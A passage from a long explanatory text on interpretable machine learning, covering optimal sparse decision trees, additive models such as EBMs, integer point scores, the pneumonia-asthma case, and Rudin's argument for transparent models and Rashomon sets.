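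Splitting at $x_1 = 0.5$ and then splitting both halves at $x_2 = 0.5$ isolates the four clusters and brings the error to zero. Under the objective above, the best trees of each size score as follows:

| Leaves | Lowest error | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $1/2 + \lambda$ |
| 2 | 1/2 | $1/2 + 2\lambda$ |
| 3 | 1/4 | $1/4 + 3\lambda$ |
| 4 | 0 | $4\lambda$ |

The four-leaf tree beats the single leaf when $4\lambda < 1/2 + \lambda$, or $\lambda < 1/6$. It beats the three-leaf tree when $\lambda < 1/4$, and the two-leaf tree is never the best. An optimal search therefore finds the perfect four-leaf tree at any penalty per leaf below 1/6. The greedy algorithm misses it even when $\lambda = 0$, because the first split reduces the error only when further splits follow it.

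The greedy algorithm can still fail even when its splits are not required to bring an improvement. If the table had only these two yes/no features, it could split on either one and then on the other. But if the table also had a column of coin flips, 27 of the 50 heads and 23 of the 50 tails might be positive by chance. Splitting on the coin would then reduce the errors from 50 to 46, so the greedy algorithm would split on it before either of the features that matter. Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees*, prove that this happens whenever the two real features are exactly balanced and some irrelevant one is not.

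Continuous features cause a similar problem. When the cases are spread over the whole square, CART's first split fits random noise and tends to fall near the edge, according to *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023). *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) shows that forcing the first split to the midpoint lets the same greedy algorithm complete a perfect tree of depth two (at most two tests per case). *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves that greedy trees and ensembles of them have a high expected error on XOR when there are many irrelevant features.

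Such perfect symmetry is rare in real data. A feature that matters in combination with another usually has at least a weak effect of its own, which a greedy algorithm can detect. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) prove in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that a greedy tree can be arbitrarily worse than one grown by looking ahead, but they also cite studies in which the average gap between greedy and optimal trees is only one or two percentage points.

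### How bounds prune the search

Finding the best tree is NP-hard, and checking every tree is infeasible. Hu and colleagues count about 5 million different trees of depth three for 10 yes/no features, and about $10^{21}$ of depth four. Their algorithm and GOSDT use branch and bound, which keeps the best score found so far and discards whole groups of trees once it can prove that none will beat that score.

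In the XOR example with $\lambda = 0.05$, the single leaf scores 0.55 and the four-leaf tree scores 0.20. Once the search has found the four-leaf tree, it can ignore every tree with five or more leaves, because the leaf penalty alone would be at least 0.25.

Errors that are already certain allow more pruning. Suppose that on another dataset the best score so far is also 0.20, and the search reaches a partly grown tree with three leaves, one of which is final and misclassifies 6% of all cases. Even if further splits removed every other error, the score would be at least $0.06 + 3 \times 0.05 = 0.21$, so the algorithm drops this tree and everything that could grow from it. If the final leaf misclassified only 2%, the bound would be 0.17, which is below 0.20. But growing the tree adds at least one leaf and raises the bound to 0.22, so the algorithm can still discard all its descendants.

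A group of cases can also be too small to split. Splitting adds a leaf, so it must reduce the error by at least $\lambda$ to be worthwhile. A single leaf misclassifies at most half of its group, so the group must contain at least $2\lambda$ of the data. With $\lambda = 0.05$, no optimal tree splits a group with less than 10% of the cases.

Hu and colleagues allow a split that reduces the error by less than $\lambda$ only if the tree splits at least one of the resulting groups again. Rejecting every split below that threshold would rule out the tree that solves XOR, because its first split doesn't reduce the error at all.

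GOSDT adds bounds on parts of the tree. For any group of cases, the worst possible score is that of a single leaf. The best possible score is the penalty for one leaf plus the errors that no tree can avoid, which come from cases with identical features but different labels. Both limits move toward the true value as the search proceeds. If a split on debt is guaranteed to score 0.18 or lower, and a split on age can't score below 0.21, the algorithm drops the split on age without computing its exact score. GOSDT also identifies each subproblem by the cases in it. People with an income of at least 50 and a debt under 30 form the same group whichever test came first, so GOSDT solves their part of the tree only once.

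Continuous features make the search much larger. GOSDT turns each one into a series of yes/no features, one for every gap between neighbouring values, so a column with 1,000 different incomes becomes 999 features. Some earlier programs saved time by not allowing a split between two neighbouring cases of the same class. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset where this restriction lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

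Zou and colleagues use a different bound that works directly with thresholds. Moving a threshold past 20 applicants changes the number of errors in the best tree by at most 20. If the best tree that starts with an income threshold of 50 makes 120 errors, and the program has already found another tree that makes 100, it can skip every income threshold within 20 applicants of 50.

Exact search is still limited to fairly small trees. Zou and colleagues report that exact methods reach about depth three with continuous features, and that methods restricted to yes/no features struggle beyond depth five on large datasets. Newer algorithms combine exact and greedy search. Babbar and colleagues found that greedy choices do the most damage near the top of a tree and little near the leaves, so their SPLIT algorithm searches thoroughly at the top and assumes greedy splits below. It can then replace the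 lower parts with optimal ones. Zou and colleagues' method uses greedy subtrees to evaluate the splits above them, and it can train trees of depth eight on up to 60 million cases. It guarantees the best tree only at depth two, which is enough to solve XOR.

### Why people want these boundaries

The main advantage of trees, rules and boxes is that their limits are in the features' own units. A bank manager can compare "debt under 30" with the bank's policy and see when a limit is unreasonable. In the loan tree, someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 29 gets a loan, while someone with an income of 49 and a debt of 6 does not. A manager who reads the tree will probably object. In a neural network, the same oddity might go unnoticed until a customer complained.

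A tree that makes the decisions itself also gives the exact reason for each one, which is the rule that the applicant satisfies. A surrogate tree, by contrast, sometimes explains a decision that the network did not make.

Readers can also see what would change the answer. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 is refused under the rule for incomes under 50 and debts of 5 or more. The nearest approving rules require either 10 more in income or a debt under 5. Which change is easier depends on the applicant, but the tree shows both. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove that, for decision trees in general, every minimal answer to "why not a different result?" corresponds to the conditions on one of the tree's paths.

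These advantages depend on the tree being small, and some simple boundaries require a large one.

### The cost of a diagonal

Suppose the true boundary on the unit square is the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, with positive cases above it and cases spread evenly over the square. A tree can only approximate the line with a staircase. Divide the square into $k$ vertical strips of equal width and cut each strip horizontally where the diagonal crosses its middle. In each strip, the step and the diagonal enclose two small triangles, where the tree gives the wrong answer. Both short sides of each triangle are $1/(2k)$ long, so its area is $1/(8k^2)$. With two triangles in each of $k$ strips, the total error is

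$$k \times 2 \times \frac{1}{8k^2} = \frac{1}{4k}$$

An error of 1% requires 25 strips, or 50 leaves, since each strip has two. Halving the error doubles the number of leaves. A single linear inequality classifies every case correctly. The tree grows quickly with more features. For the plane $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 1.5$ in the unit cube, the same construction needs a grid of 625 columns for an error of about 1%.

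Free-standing boxes have the same difficulty. In *Full High-Dimensional Intelligible Learning in 2-D Lossless Visualization Space*, Kovalerchuk and Phan (2023) acknowledge that a box covers only nearby cases, so several boxes are usually needed to replace one linear rule.

The calculation assumes that the classes separate perfectly at the line, which makes the staircase look worse than it often is. If the probability of a positive case instead equals $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, rising steadily from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1), cases close to the line are positive about half the time, and putting them on the wrong side adds little error. The extra error of a $k$-strip staircase over the diagonal is then $1/(24k^2)$, so two strips, with four leaves, add only about one percentage point. Even the exact diagonal misclassifies a third of the cases. A bank whose borrowers are this unpredictable would lose little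 accuracy by using the small tree.

When the classes separate sharply, the bank can allow oblique splits, which test a weighted sum of features rather than one feature. An oblique tree needs only one test, whether $x_1 + x_2$ is at least 1, and two leaves. Hu and colleagues leave oblique trees out of their work because they can be less interpretable. Their interpretability depends mostly on the number of features in each test. "Income is at least 20 plus twice the debt" is easy to understand, but a weighted sum of thirty features is as hard to read as a logistic regression of that size, and a tree might contain a dozen such sums.

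Another solution is to add a column for income minus twice the debt. An ordinary tree can then reproduce the earlier logistic regression's line with one threshold at 20. Lenders already use combined features, such as debt ratios. But someone has to think of the right combination, which is easier for a bank with decades of experience than for a researcher with a new dataset.

### Conditions that do no work

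A path through a tree can include conditions that have no effect on the answer. When the loan tree refuses someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 40, for example, the income test makes no difference. Izza and colleagues prove that a path can be arbitrarily many times longer than the reason it contains, even in the smallest tree that computes a given function. They found redundant conditions in trees from many learning algorithms, including optimal sparse trees, and in example trees from textbooks. They warn that an unnecessary condition could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

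To remove the redundancy, a program drops one condition at a time from the path and checks whether the remaining conditions could now lead to a leaf with a different answer. If they could, it puts the condition back. In the example, dropping the income condition still leaves only refusals, but dropping the debt condition as well would allow approvals, so the reason shrinks to "debt is 30 or more". The shortened reason is still exact and every condition left in it is necessary, though it may not be the shortest possible reason. Izza and colleagues report that this takes negligible time in practice. A bank that gives applicants reasons from a tree should therefore shorten the paths first, even though trees are supposed to explain themselves.

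### Overlapping boxes in many dimensions

Hyperblocks can overlap, unlike the leaves of a tree, and this problem gets worse as the number of features grows. Snyder and colleagues found that even their largest boxes often contained mostly the same cases, with slightly different limits. A new case can also fall into boxes of different classes. Their model then takes a vote in which each box counts for one divided by the number of boxes in its class. If a tumour falls into two of five benign boxes and one of two malignant ones, benign gets 0.4 and malignant 0.5, so the model classifies the tumour as malignant. A doctor can follow this arithmetic, but the result depends partly on something unrelated to the patient, the number of boxes the program made for each class.

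Having many features also leads to gaps in coverage. If a box covers the middle 90% of values on each of two independent features, it contains 81% of cases. With thirty such features, it contains about 4%. A box can therefore cover many cases only if it leaves most features unrestricted or barely restricts them, so it is important to remove unnecessary limits.

Recaido and Kovalerchuk avoid overlaps by taking their boxes from a decision tree. On a classic dataset of 150 irises, the three largest boxes each contained a single species and together held 140 flowers. The other ten needed several small boxes. Kovalerchuk and Phan find boxes one at a time on a flat chart that shows each case as a path. They choose a large, nearly pure box, remove the cases in it, and repeat. On the breast cancer data, their first box held 382 benign cases and no malignant ones. Each later rule applies only to cases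 outside the earlier boxes, so the rules can't conflict, but, as in a rule list, each later rule has exceptions it doesn't state. Kovalerchuk and Phan treat a box with fewer than 17 of the 683 cases as probably overfitted, and either attach it to a larger box or leave its cases unclassified. For a cancer diagnosis, leaving a case unclassified is often the better choice, since a doctor can then look at it.

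### Trees that change with the data

A small change in the training data can produce a very different tree. Suppose that among 1,000 applicants, the best first split on income makes 180 errors and the best first split on years in the current job makes 182. If a few records change, the split on years in the job may become the better one. The new tree then starts with that split, so each branch receives different people and all the later splits may change too. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) describes how this affects hospitals, which often train a tree on a small dataset and retrain it as more patients' records arrive. The new tree may look very different from the one the doctors learned to use.

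*Optimal Survival Trees* (2020), which studies trees that predict the time until an event such as death, found that optimal trees were generally slightly more stable than greedy ones because they tended to be closer to the true tree. Random noise in the features affected both kinds similarly. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* takes a more direct approach to stability by measuring how much trees differ and including stability in the training.

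*Boosted decision trees* (2022) notes that very different trees can also predict about equally well when the training samples are large enough, though with small samples performance can vary widely too. A bank with plenty of data might lose no accuracy when its tree changes, and whichever tree it uses still gives the exact reason for each decision. But instability weakens any conclusion about the world drawn from the tree's structure. The Colorado judge who saw a split on District N took it as proof that colleagues there were slow. Before acting on that, the court should have checked whether the split also appeared in trees grown from other samples of its cases.

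## Additive models and point scores as readable boundaries

A tree needs 50 leaves to come within 1% of a diagonal boundary, because every leaf is a box. An additive model avoids this problem by giving each feature its own curve and adding up the curves' values:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant and $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$. The last sum is optional and covers a few selected pairs of features. Statisticians call this kind of model a generalized additive model, or GAM. At a threshold of 0.5, its decision boundary is the set of cases where the right-hand side is zero.

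Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Räz (2024) points out in *ML interpretability* that a linear model has the same response to a given change in a feature everywhere. In an additive model without pair terms, the effect of changing a feature can depend on that feature's starting value, but not on the other features.

Suppose defaults are common among borrowers in their twenties, rare around 50, and common again after retirement. Logistic regression has one weight for age, so its predicted risk must either rise or fall steadily with age. The best fit may be nearly flat, wrongly suggesting that age hardly matters. An additive model can fit a curve that falls and then rises. On a chart of age against debt, the boundary bends accordingly, and the bank tolerates more debt at 50 than at 25 or 75. With thirty features, nobody can draw that chart, but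 anyone can still look at thirty separate plots, one per feature. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) notes that these plots exactly describe how the model computes a prediction.

Additive models without pair terms cannot represent some boundaries. In the XOR pattern, the scores of the two positive corners, (0, 1) and (1, 0), add up to $2\beta_0 + f_1(0) + f_1(1) + f_2(0) + f_2(1)$, and the scores of the two negative corners add up to the same total. The positives therefore can't both score above zero while the negatives both score below it. Adding one pair term makes this separation possible.

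### Reading a single decision

Suppose the bank's additive model predicts the probability of default, and one applicant gets these contributions:

| Term | Contribution to log-odds of default |
|---|---|
| Constant | −2.0 |
| Age | +0.8 |
| Debt | +1.5 |
| Payment history | −0.6 |
| Total | −0.3 |

The predicted probability is $1/(1 + e^{0.3})$, or about 0.43. The constant alone would give 0.12. The debt term multiplies the odds of default by about 4.5, and the good payment record multiplies them by about 0.55.

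If the bank refuses anyone with a probability of 0.5 or more, this applicant's score is 0.3 below the boundary. A few late payments that raised the payment term from −0.6 to −0.3 would put the applicant exactly on the boundary.

A real bank would probably refuse at a much lower risk, say 0.2. The boundary is then at a total of −1.39, and the applicant is refused. A loan officer can look at the debt curve to see what would help. If the curve falls from +1.5 at a debt of 30 thousand to +0.4 at 20 thousand, paying off ten thousand brings the total to −1.4 and the probability to just under 0.2, so the bank approves the loan. The same repayment lowers the total by 1.1 for everyone with a debt of 30 thousand, whatever their age or payment history, whereas in the ten-unit network the effect of debt depended on income.

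### Fitting an Explainable Boosting Machine

Early additive models used splines for their curves, while the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) uses boosted trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the EBM as open-source software from Microsoft in *InterpretML*. Ordinary boosting produces hundreds of trees that no one can add up, but an EBM makes this easy by restricting each tree to a single feature.

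The program first sorts each feature's values into bins, usually a few hundred at most. It starts from the overall log-odds, which are about −2.0 if 12% of past borrowers defaulted. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the next stage, cyclic boosting. The program grows a shallow tree on one feature, say age, to predict the starting model's errors. If 20% of borrowers under 30 defaulted, that model underestimates their risk by eight percentage points, so the tree gives them a positive correction. The program adds only a small fraction of it, perhaps 1%, to the age curve. It then grows a tree on debt to predict the errors that remain, then one on payment history, and so on through all the features before returning to age. It may repeat this cycle thousands of times.

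Every tree in the age curve tests only age, so the program can merge them into one table with a number for each age bin. To make a prediction, the program looks up one number per feature and adds them.

The small steps matter when features are correlated. If each new tree could use whichever feature helped most, a strong feature would absorb much of the signal from weaker ones that resemble it. Cycling through the features lets each one contribute, and because the steps are tiny, the order of the features makes almost no difference. The program also repeats the procedure on many random resamples of the data and averages the curves. This reduces noise, and the spread among the resampled curves provides rough error bars.

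Pair terms come last. The usual method, FAST, looks for pairs of features that would reduce the errors left by the one-feature curves, and adds the most useful ones. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) reviews FAST and several other methods. Each pair term appears as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the term's contribution.

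In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) report that EBMs are among the most accurate transparent models for predicting numbers, but that no transparent method led consistently in classification.

### Point scores

A point score is an even simpler additive model. Each curve has only one or a few steps, and each step is worth a small whole number of points. Doctors use one called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two points for an earlier stroke. A 76-year-old with diabetes and an earlier stroke has four points, which corresponds to a risk of 8.5%. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) traces point scores back to a parole model of 1928. Courts still use such scores,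 and lenders' credit scorecards have the same form.

A panel of experts chose the points in CHADS₂. To derive points from data, analysts have traditionally fitted a logistic regression and rounded the weights. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of rounding going wrong, in which the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The strongest feature then counts the same as each of the next two, and the last three drop out of the score, although their combined weight was almost equal to the second feature's.

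Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, searches for the best whole-number points directly. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + C_0 \times \text{number of features used}$$

where $s_i$ is the total score of case $i$, including a constant, and $y_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on its class. The first part, the logistic loss, is low when the model gives high probabilities to what actually happened. The analyst chooses $C_0$, the price of a feature, which works like the price of a leaf in an optimal tree.

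With ten features and points from −5 to 5, there are about 26 billion possible scores, even before choosing the constant. RiskSLIM can avoid checking them all because the loss is bowl-shaped. A flat plane that touches the bowl at one point is below it everywhere else, so a set of such planes gives an underestimate of the loss that is quick to compute. The algorithm uses this underestimate for branch and bound, discarding whole regions of possible scores the way the optimal tree search discards groups of trees. When it reaches a promising whole-number solution, it computes the true loss there and adds another plane. Once no regions remain, it has proved that its score is the best possible.

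If a hospital allows at most five features and the best possible score is still inaccurate, the hospital can tell from the proof that its requirements caused the inaccuracy, not the algorithm. But the search can be slow. RiskSLIM needed almost four hours to find the best score on an artificial problem with 20 features.

FasterRisk gives up the proof to run faster. It first builds models with decimal weights, adding one feature at a time and keeping the ten best models at each size. It then swaps single features to find other models that fit almost as well. Finally, it multiplies each model's weights by various constants before rounding them. Multiplying the six weights above by 3, for example, gives 4.35, 2.61, 2.49, 1.41, 0.69 and 0.45. Even simple rounding then produces 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which preserves far more of the original model. The table that converts points to risk divides by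 3 to undo the scaling. FasterRisk rounds more carefully, one weight at a time, so that later choices can offset earlier errors. It finishes within minutes, whereas on credit data from FICO, RiskSLIM could not finish within 15 minutes for any score with more than one feature.

### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the mid-1990s medical project behind the best-known argument for additive models. Researchers at several institutions wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

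The project also tested a program that learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home the patients who most needed hospital care.

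The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature. But they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that no one knew about. Pregnant women, for instance, might also survive more often because doctors treated them aggressively. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could change the weight on asthma.

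Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pair terms on one of the project's datasets, which had 46 features and 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The original neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the additive model was roughly as accurate as the network.

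The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a plot that anyone could see and edit. An expert could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. The training procedure centres each curve to average zero across patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions overall. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients too received earlier and more aggressive care. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed either pattern, so these two are stronger evidence that readable curves are useful than the asthma term, which Caruana and colleagues already knew to look for.

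Editing a curve requires knowledge that isn't in the data. Deleting the asthma term treats asthma as harmless, although it is dangerous without hospital care. An expert who redraws the curve has to decide how far to raise it, but records of patients who received intensive care cannot show what would have happened without that care. Related features that remain in the model, such as wheezing, might also carry some of the misleading effect.

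The same caution applies to curves that look plausible. In the pneumonia model, the risk from age is flat until 50, rises slowly to 66, jumps slightly at 67, then rises quickly until the late eighties and levels off. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's health insurance or activity, but warn that such details could come from overfitting or from correlation with something unmeasured. Adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the other curves. A curve shows exactly how the prediction depends on a feature, but not what would happen to a person if the feature changed. When the loan applicant pays off ten thousand in debt, the bank's estimate falls by exactly 1.1 in log-odds, but the person's real chance of default may change by more or less than that, or not at all.

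### The cost of pair terms

Pair terms make a model more accurate, but a reader can no longer interpret each feature separately. The pneumonia model has a curve for age and a heat map for age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the heat map gives the highest risk to the youngest, while among those without cancer, risk rises with age. To find how age affects a patient's predicted risk, a doctor has to combine the curve with every heat map that involves age. Zhang and colleagues add that a pair term can absorb part of the effect that belongs in the one-feature curves, unless the training procedure prevents it.

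The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features. The pneumonia data had 1,035 possible pairs, and the model used ten. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features. Those features form about 7.8 million pairs. The final model had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to read, so the researchers sorted the terms by their contribution to each patient's risk. For a patient with a predicted probability of 93%, the top four terms were all counts of earlier hospital stays. Sorting the terms explains individual predictions well, but it is a poor way to discover an unexpected problem like the asthma term, because no one reviews the whole model.

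### Correlated features

Suppose that debt and the number of credit cards rise and fall together perfectly. The model can then move any amount of risk from one curve to the other without changing a single prediction. In symbols, if $x_2$ is always equal to $x_1$, then for any function $h$,

$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) = [f_1(x_1) + h(x_1)] + [f_2(x_2) - h(x_2)]$$

Statisticians call this concurvity. It also occurs when the relationship between the features is nonlinear, and more weakly when the features are strongly but not perfectly correlated. The data then give the bank little basis for telling a refused applicant whether the problem was the debt or the cards.

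In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) tested a remedy on neural additive models, which use a small neural network for each curve. They added a penalty for correlation between the curves' outputs. In one experiment, the outcome depended on only one of two features. When the two features were identical, the unpenalised model used both, while the penalised model used only one, at random. When their correlation was 0.9, the penalised model was more likely to use the feature that determined the outcome. The penalty usually reduced accuracy only slightly.

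Zhang and colleagues are less optimistic, because the penalty measures only linear correlation and the curves in their own test still depended on each other nonlinearly. A model that uses fewer features can also mislead. They generated data in which the outcome depended directly on features 1, 5 and 6, while feature 5 was mostly determined by feature 3. A model using features 1, 3 and 6 had an RMSE of 0.539, against 0.528 for one using features 1, 5 and 6. Its plots would lead a reader to think that feature 3 acts directly on the outcome and that feature 5 is irrelevant.

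### Equally accurate models with different curves

Even with the same features, the curves depend on the fitting method. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several methods on ten datasets. The average AUCs of the four best methods differed by less than 0.2 percentage points, but their plots sometimes supported opposite conclusions.

The COMPAS dataset records which defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended. A standard EBM trained on it showed a clear effect of race. A variant that always chose the most useful feature for its next tree, instead of cycling through them all, showed almost none. Their AUCs were nearly the same, at 74.3% and 74.5%. The variant's predictions may still be related to race, because other features that correlate with race may carry the same information. Someone who looked only at that model's plots could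 easily conclude that the data contained no racial bias.

Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based methods such as EBMs, partly because they can reveal abrupt changes that smooth splines miss. In data from intensive care patients, the EBM's risk curve dropped sharply at a value of 332 on a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen. Someone had filled in missing values with the average, 332, mostly for healthier patients. The EBM's curve for blood pressure also dipped near 175, 200 and 225, and they suggest this is probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those levels. Their simulations make this explanation less certain, because the tree-based methods still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225 when the artificial outcomes came from a smooth blood pressure curve.

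Newer work tries to show how far a reader can trust a curve. The usual error bars come from retraining the model on many resamples, which is slow and has little theoretical justification. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) change the boosting procedure so that it averages the trees instead of summing them. The average converges to kernel ridge regression, a well-understood statistical method, and they use this result to derive a confidence interval for each curve. After training, the time to compute the intervals depends on the number of features and bins, not the number of cases. The interval indicates how much a curve would move if someone collected new data and retrained the same model. It doesn't cover what another fitting method would have produced, and the theory assumes that the true relationship is a sum of one-feature curves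 plus noise.

Zhang and colleagues suggest giving experts several good models instead of one. FasterRisk does this by returning a sample of the Rashomon set, the set of all models of a given type that are nearly as accurate as the best. Liu and colleagues print two of its point scores for estimating whether a breast lesion is malignant, with test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859. Both give four points for an irregular shape. The first also subtracts two points for an oval shape, while the second instead adds one point for an age of at least 45. For a 50-year-old with an oval lesion and none of the other listed features, the first gives a risk of 23% and the second gives 35%. A doctor with only one of these scores would not know that a similarly accurate one gives a different risk.

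## The case for using transparent models from the start

A bank can use sparse trees, additive models or point scores to build a model that its staff can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped develop many of these methods, argues that the bank should use such a model for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining an opaque one. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives practical reasons: explanations of opaque models are unreliable, and readable models help experts find errors and help the people affected contest decisions. Rudin and several colleagues have since argued mathematically that a readable model can often be as accurate as an opaque one.

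### Explanations that differ from the model

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong." If an explanation reproduced everything the model computes, it would be the model, and the bank could use it instead. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere. If a surrogate has 90% fidelity, a tenth of applicants get a false explanation, and no applicant can tell whether theirs is false.

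The bank can run both models on every applicant and see where their answers differ. But two models can give the same answer for different reasons. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. Race correlates with age and criminal history, so a surrogate that uses race can closely copy a model that ignores it. Because the formula is secret, outsiders cannot determine whether COMPAS uses race.

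An explanation can also be correct but give almost no information. Saliency maps highlight the most influential parts of an image. Rudin shows two for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. They show which pixels mattered but not how the network used them.

The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to surrogates, which stand in for the whole model. A narrower explanation can be exactly true. For example, the bank can rerun the network to check that another ten thousand in income would have changed the output. Rudin objects that several such changes usually exist and that the bank does not know which one the applicant would find easiest, but this makes the explanation less useful, not false.

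### Finding errors in the data

In 2007 Rudin began a project to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers, accounting records of electrical cables going back to the late nineteenth century, and results from a new inspection programme. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and complex methods such as boosting did no better than logistic regression.

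The larger gains came from improving the data. Power engineers could understand the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team correct the dataset and abandon false assumptions about how the data had been generated. Performance then improved significantly. The most accurate models were sparse and used meaningful features that the team had developed along the way. Rudin concludes that interpretability can lead to higher accuracy, the reverse of the usual trade-off. A benchmark that compares algorithms on a fixed dataset would not show this effect.

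Rudin gives no figure for the improvement, and no second team tried the same project with an opaque model and post-hoc explanations. Those explanations might have exposed some of the same errors. In another case, researchers found that a network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays was using the word "portable", which appeared on some images and indicated the equipment type. Rudin acknowledges that explaining the opaque model would have been enough to reveal this problem.

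Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. Rudin's proposed alternative, a rule list, needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences, which would lower that figure to about 3%. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18–20, for people aged 21–23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. A defendant could easily check all three facts, and a judge could see that the list ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, though many judges may not know this. But Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it, so the comparison is a better argument against secrecy and long questionnaires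 than against complex models.

### Duties to give reasons

Some people already have a legal right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that, under the EU's data protection regulation, Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but it may help to say how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that this information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. The ruling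 does not require transparent models, and a readable formula sent without any explanation would probably fall short, as would a surrogate that uses different features from the real model.

Rudin suggests stricter rules. One would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate transparent model exists. A weaker rule would make organisations that introduce an opaque model report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, would allow exceptions, for example where nobody needs a reason for the decision or where building a transparent model is impractical. The effect of the first rule depends on how often an equally accurate transparent model exists.

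### The Rashomon set

Breiman observed in 2001 that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it formally. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of models, such as all trees of depth four, let $\hat{L}(f)$ be the average loss of model $f$ on the training data, and let $\hat{f}$ be the model in the class with the lowest loss. For a margin $\theta \ge 0$, the Rashomon set is

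$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta\}$$

If the loss is the error rate, the best tree has an error of 28%, and $\theta$ is 0.01, then the Rashomon set contains every tree with an error of up to 29%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that belongs to this set.

Rudin argues informally that if many different models are nearly as good as the best one, at least one of them is probably readable. Whether this is true depends on how the readable models are spread among the others.

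### From many good models to simple ones

Point scores are logistic regressions with whole-number weights, a smaller and simpler class within the large class of logistic regressions with decimal weights. With two features and a fixed constant, every logistic regression is a point on a plane, and the point scores are the corners of a grid of unit squares. No point on the plane is more than 0.71 from a corner. Suppose the good models form a disc. A disc of radius 0.5 may fall between the corners and contain no point score. A disc of radius 0.71 or more always contains at least one, and a disc of radius 3 contains about 28.

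Semenova and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that every complex model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within some distance $\delta$. They then fit as many non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$ as possible into the set. Each ball contains the simple model close to its centre, and these models are all different because the balls do not overlap, so the set contains at least as many simple models as balls. The maximum number of balls, called the packing number, grows with the size of the set. The proof also requires a smooth loss, meaning that a small change in the model changes the loss only slightly. Otherwise, a simple model could be very close to a good complex one and still predict badly.

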